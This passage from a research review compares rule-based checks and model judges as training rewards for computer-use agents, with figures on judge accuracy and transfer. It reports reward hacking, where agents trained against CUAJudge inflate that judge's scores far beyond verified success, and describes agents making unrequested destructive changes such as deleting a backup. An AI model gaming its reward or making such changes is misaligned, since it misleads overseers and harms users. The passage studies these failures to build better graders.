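The rule-based checks measured success in both columns. This should have favoured the agents trained with them, but the agents trained with SeekJudge still did 3.3 points better on the held-out tasks, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors. The agents trained with the rules did better in one of the six combinations.

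The result doesn't show that SeekJudge had better information than the rules about whether a run had succeeded. The agents trained with rules learned more about the training tasks, but less of what they learned carried over to new ones. There were only 12 to 24 training and test tasks of each type, so these agents may have learned habits that worked only on the training tasks. The other two model judges did worse than the rules on average, so relying on transcripts isn't an advantage in itself.

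SeekJudge also gives a more detailed reward than pass or fail, including scores for individual steps. Wan and colleagues tested how much this mattered with one agent on the presentation tasks. The agent succeeded on 30.4% of held-out tasks when the rules supplied its reward, 35.9% with a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge, and 38.8% with the full version. The detail may have helped, but it doesn't explain the whole difference between SeekJudge and the rules in that setting.

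SeekJudge wasn't fully independent of the rules either. Its last stage converts several scores into one reward, and the researchers had fitted this stage to about 1,000 runs labelled by the rules. When they replaced it with a version fitted without any runs from these environments, success on the presentation tasks was 36.5%, still higher than with the rules.

Wan and colleagues also tracked whether the agents were learning to satisfy the judges without doing the tasks. For one of the two agents, they compared the rise in each judge's pass rate with the rise in the rules' pass rate on the same training runs:

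| Judge used as the reward | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

By CUAJudge's scores alone, its agent seemed to be improving fastest, but most of that improvement did not show up in the rule-based scores. The rules may have wrongly rejected some good work, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 25-point difference. Checking the environment can therefore be useful even when a judge supplies the reward, because it gives developers a separate measure of progress.

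The rules do make mistakes. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues had an agentic judge, Codex, assess about 1,000 runs that already had rule-based verdicts. Codex and the rules disagreed on 71. A person who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with Codex on 48 of these and with the rules on 23. Nobody rechecked the runs on which Codex and the rules agreed, so any errors they shared would have been missed. Codex is much more expensive to run than SeekJudge, which makes it less practical for judging every run in training.

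Results on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs labelled by people, show which kind of mistake the rules tend to make:

| Grader | Share of passed runs that had succeeded | Share of successful runs that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| SeekJudge | 74.2% | 79.2% |

A pass from the rules was more trustworthy, but the rules rejected 44% of the successful runs. A rule can reject valid answers that nobody anticipated, and it can also become outdated. If a task asks for a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one, the stored answer is wrong until someone updates it. Reading more of the environment won't help a program that compares what it finds with an outdated answer.

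### Judges that can query the environment

A model judge doesn't have to rely on the transcript alone. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe VAGEN, a judge that can inspect the environment after the agent finishes. It works in three stages:

1. It looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's stated plans, which may contain mistakes.
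2. If the outcome is still unclear, it opens earlier screenshots.
3. If these don't settle the matter, it runs commands or clicks through the applications to look for evidence.

To buy a particular book, an agent has to open a shop, search, order and pay, while the judge may only need to look at the order page. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a success rate of 55.9% when performing tasks and 83.1% when verifying them. On AndroidWorld, the figures were 62.1% and 93.1%.

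Cui and colleagues take these figures as evidence that verifying a task is easier than doing it, but the comparison favours the verifier because it has only two possible verdicts, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Its success rate of 83.1% means about one verdict in six was wrong. The verifier also took an average of 17.4 steps on the desktop tasks, so it is much slower than a simple database query.

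A judge like this can discover things the transcript doesn't show, such as a file that was never saved. It can also accept an unusual but valid solution that a fixed check would reject. It is less suited to finding unrequested changes, because it stops as soon as it has enough evidence about the task. If an agent completes the task but also deletes a backup, the final screenshot may look fine, so nothing prompts the judge to search for damage.

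Even if the judge did search, the final state might not show what the agent changed. An unexpected file could have been created by the agent or been there from the start, and a deleted file may leave nothing to find. The judge would need a copy of the initial state or a list of changes. It also has to run before the training system resets the environment, and its own commands could alter the state it is inspecting. Cui and colleagues restrict the judge to read-only commands so that they can get several verdicts on the same run.

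It is unclear whether access to the environment makes such a judge a better training reward than rules. According to Wan and colleagues, previous studies that used VAGEN as a reward compared it only with other model judges or with an untrained agent.

### Separating the evidence from the grader

Checking the environment improves most on judging the transcript when the application stores the result and somebody has specified what to check, such as the contents of a spreadsheet cell or whether a calendar entry exists. It doesn't help with requirements for the agent's conduct, such as asking before cancelling or reporting a failure honestly, unless the environment records that conduct. To check those requirements, a grader needs the transcript or a log of actions.

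Unrequested changes that nobody anticipated are harder to check. A program can list every difference between the initial and final states, as Agent-Diff does, but it can't decide which of the unanticipated changes the user would mind. A model judge could decide that from the short list of changes instead of a long transcript, which might avoid some of the distraction that Wan and colleagues measured. None of these studies tested giving such a list to a model judge.

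One experiment could separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the grader. Researchers would take a set of correct runs and plant one fault in a copy of each, as Mohammadi did. Half the faults would break a written condition, and the other half would cause harm that most users would object to but no written condition covers. A program and a model would each grade every run four times, using the transcript, the final state, the change of state, and all three together. Δ would show which combinations of grader and evidence really detected the faults.

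A second stage would train copies of the same agent with the most promising rewards and measure both kinds of fault on new tasks. This stage is needed because training an agent against a judge can make the judge less accurate, as seems to have happened with CUAJudge.

The results for faults that break no written condition would be the most informative. If the model detected many more of these faults when it saw the change of state, better access to the environment would partly make up for incomplete specifications. If it still caught only faults that broke a written condition, developers would have to keep finding and writing the missing conditions themselves.
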